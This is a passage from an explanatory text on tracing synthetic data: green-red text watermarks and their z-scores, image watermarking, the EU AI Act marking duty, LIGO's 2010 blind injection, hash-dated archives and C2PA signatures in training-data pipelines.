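The opposite approach is to mark synthetic content when a program generates it. A label in the file's metadata is easy to lose, so some developers put a *watermark* in the content itself, a pattern that people don't notice but a program can find.

A simple text watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", in a way that changes with each preceding word. The language model then slightly favours green words. Someone writing without the key will choose green words about half the time. In a text of *n* words with *g* green ones, the detector computes

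z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4),

which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. If 130 of 200 words are green, *z* is 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high.

Rewriting weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half of the marked words, the expected number of green words falls to 115 and *z* falls to 2.1, a score that about one unmarked text in 50 would reach. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate would miss such a text more than half the time. A text twice as long with the same share of green words would have a *z* of 3, so the watermark survives editing better in long texts than in short ones.

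Images offer more room for a watermark because they contain so many pixels. Google's *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a system in which one program adds an invisible pattern to a finished image and a matching program looks for it. This mark can survive when a website strips the metadata. But in *MarkNull*'s (2026) test of 20 images, Google's watermark withstood one kind of attack and failed under stronger ones. Finding the watermark is still good evidence that an image is synthetic, but not finding it is only weak evidence that the image is real, because someone may have removed it.

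Many generators never add a watermark. When a developer publishes an image model for anyone to run, users can skip a watermarking step that comes after generation. Game engines and physics simulators have no such step unless their makers build one in. Makers of physics simulators have a reason not to, because a watermark in a table of readings would have to change numbers that scientists may need to be exact.

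### The marking duty in EU law

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that produce synthetic audio, images, video or text to add a machine-readable mark showing that the output is artificially generated or manipulated. A 2026 amendment gave existing systems four more months to comply, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains.

| System or content | When the duty applies |
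|---|---|
| System placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 |
| System placed on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Content generated before 2 August 2026 | No duty to mark it retrospectively |

The last row comes from another law firm, Ropes & Gray. According to Cobalt, the European Commission nevertheless recommends marking older content where technically feasible. The Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice with practical steps for complying.

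The duty will have little effect on the AI text already online, most of which must predate it. The law also seems to leave out much simulated data. A program that calculates earthquake readings from physical formulas may not count as an AI system, and a file of readings is not obviously audio, image, video or text, so the maker of the simulated seismic file in the earlier example would probably have no duty to mark it.

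### The sealed envelope at LIGO

Some scientists have deliberately put false signals into their own instruments and kept a record of them. LIGO, a US observatory, looks for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. A passing wave slightly changes the distances between a detector's mirrors. LIGO and its European partner Virgo wanted to know whether their analysts would recognise a real wave, so they agreed to a blind test in which a few selected members could secretly add signals to the data. LIGO says these members would record what they had added, if anything, in a "Blind Injection Envelope", which would stay closed until the analysts had finished.

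On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal with the rising "chirp" expected from two objects spiralling together. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a match only about once in 7,000 years. LIGO alerted several telescopes, but their images of that part of the sky showed no matching flash. The signal could still have been real, because colliding black holes may give off no light. Before anyone opened the envelope, the team wrote a paper and voted on whether to announce a discovery, according to Scientific American. LIGO's leaders revealed the injection on 14 March 2011, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

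A detector that examined only the content would have been little use, because the team had designed the signal to look like a real wave. The analysts knew that any signal might be an injection, but only the record in the envelope could show whether this one was. NORAD's operators in 1979 had no comparable record to consult when a test scenario appeared on their screens.

The label has stayed with the data. GWOSC's *blind_injection*, a page in the public archive of LIGO's observations, lists the event under that name and describes it as a simulated signal. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* gives the times of six blind injections and tests from the same observing run. Together they cover less than 11 minutes, so a researcher who trains a model on the data can leave them out while losing little data. But the researcher has to know about the list, and someone who republished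 the raw measurements without the list or the event's name would remove the warning.

The method also depends on the people who keep the record. In October 2015, a month after LIGO registered what became the first confirmed gravitational wave, the physicist Matthew Evans considered how somebody might have faked it. In his slides (Evans, 2015), he called forging the stored data a monumental feat, because the forger would also have to reproduce many signals inside the control system. But he asked whether anyone would ever know about an injection that its maker had not recorded in the envelope.

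The two exercises that Scientific American describes took 18 months and six months, and the sociologist Harry Collins told the magazine that they could drain the team's energy. Most simulations are not secret tests, so scientists can label them from the start, which takes much less time and effort.

### Dated archives

An archive can provide evidence of origin for files that nobody signed when they were made. If a page was in a crawl from 2021, no later chatbot can have written it, so Visokay and colleagues could use such pages to measure false positives.

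An archive can prove its date to outsiders by publishing a single hash of its contents at the time of collection. To compute it, the archive builds a Merkle tree. It hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. If anyone later changes a file, the final hash no longer matches. In an archive of a billion files, a developer can check one file against the final hash with only about 30 other hashes, because halving a billion 30 times leaves roughly one.

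Nobody can now create a trusted timestamp dated 2021. If an old collection lacks one, a developer has to trust the archive's records or compare copies that separate institutions have held since then. The collection must also contain the files themselves, not just their web addresses, because the pictures at those addresses may have changed.

An old date makes it unlikely that a file contains chatbot text, but it does not prove that the file records something real. Archives from before 2022 contain machine translations, video-game clips, simulated data and invented readings. Models trained only on these archives would also lack information about later events and gradually become out of date.

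### What a data pipeline could do now

It is not known how many crawled files carry a valid C2PA signature. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites the closest figure, from a 2018 study by the watermarking company Imatag, which found copyright metadata on only 3% of images on the internet. The study predates C2PA, so it shows only that few images kept even a simple label. Signed files are probably rare today. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the standard is voluntary and that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the credentials.

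Pipelines can destroy the signatures that do reach them. The first Cosmos pipeline, for example, re-encoded every video clip, which changes the data so that the old hash no longer matches. A developer could avoid this by checking each file's signature as soon as the crawler downloads it, then storing the result and the original manifest beside the processed copy. This would need little storage and would preserve evidence that nobody can recover from the processed copy alone.

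A manifest that a website has stripped can sometimes be recovered. C2PA lets a signer store a copy of the manifest in a public repository and link it to the picture through a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a short description of the picture that survives small changes. But fingerprint matching is approximate, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that attackers can craft content that matches someone else's record and inherits its history.

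The next table compares three policies for a million crawled photos, using invented numbers. Of these photos, 800,000 are recordings and 200,000 are synthetic. Cameras have signed 1% of the recordings, 30% of the synthetic images still have a readable mark, and 20 synthetic images have a camera signature because someone photographed them on a screen.

| Policy | Recordings kept | Synthetic images kept | Synthetic share |
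|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 800,000 | 200,000 | 20% |
| Remove images marked as synthetic | 800,000 | 140,000 | 14.9% |
| Keep only images signed by a camera | 8,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

Removing marked images is worth doing in this example because it discards no recordings, although it leaves most of the synthetic images. Keeping only signed images gives a collection with very few synthetic images but discards 99% of the recordings.

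The remaining 1% would also be unrepresentative. Canon offers its system to news organisations and charges to activate it. Sony's signing licence costs US customers $24.99 a year. A collection of signed photos would therefore include many of press conferences and few taken by people with cheap phones. Whole subjects and places could disappear from the collection, as rare cases do in model collapse, even though every photo in it was real.

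Signatures are even less useful for text, because there is no sensor to sign it. A newspaper can sign an article to prove it was the publisher, but the signature would be just as valid if a chatbot had written the article.

Requiring signatures is much more practical for an organisation that owns its sensors. A common kind of signature takes 64 bytes, so signing a year of half-hourly readings from one station would add only about 1.1 megabytes. Provided its stations worked properly, the organisation could reject every unsigned reading without losing a large or unusual part of its data. It would still have to compare each station with its neighbours to find a heated thermometer.

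On the open web, signed files may be most useful for improving detectors. Researchers could measure false positives on a set of signed photos, which would be recent and mostly genuine. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos, a test on 10,000 signed ones would flag about 100, give or take 20, which is precise enough to notice if the rate doubled. Researchers would have to exclude photos of screens, and the result would apply mainly to the kind of pictures that professionals take. It might be quite wrong for other material, such as a blurry phone video of a battle.
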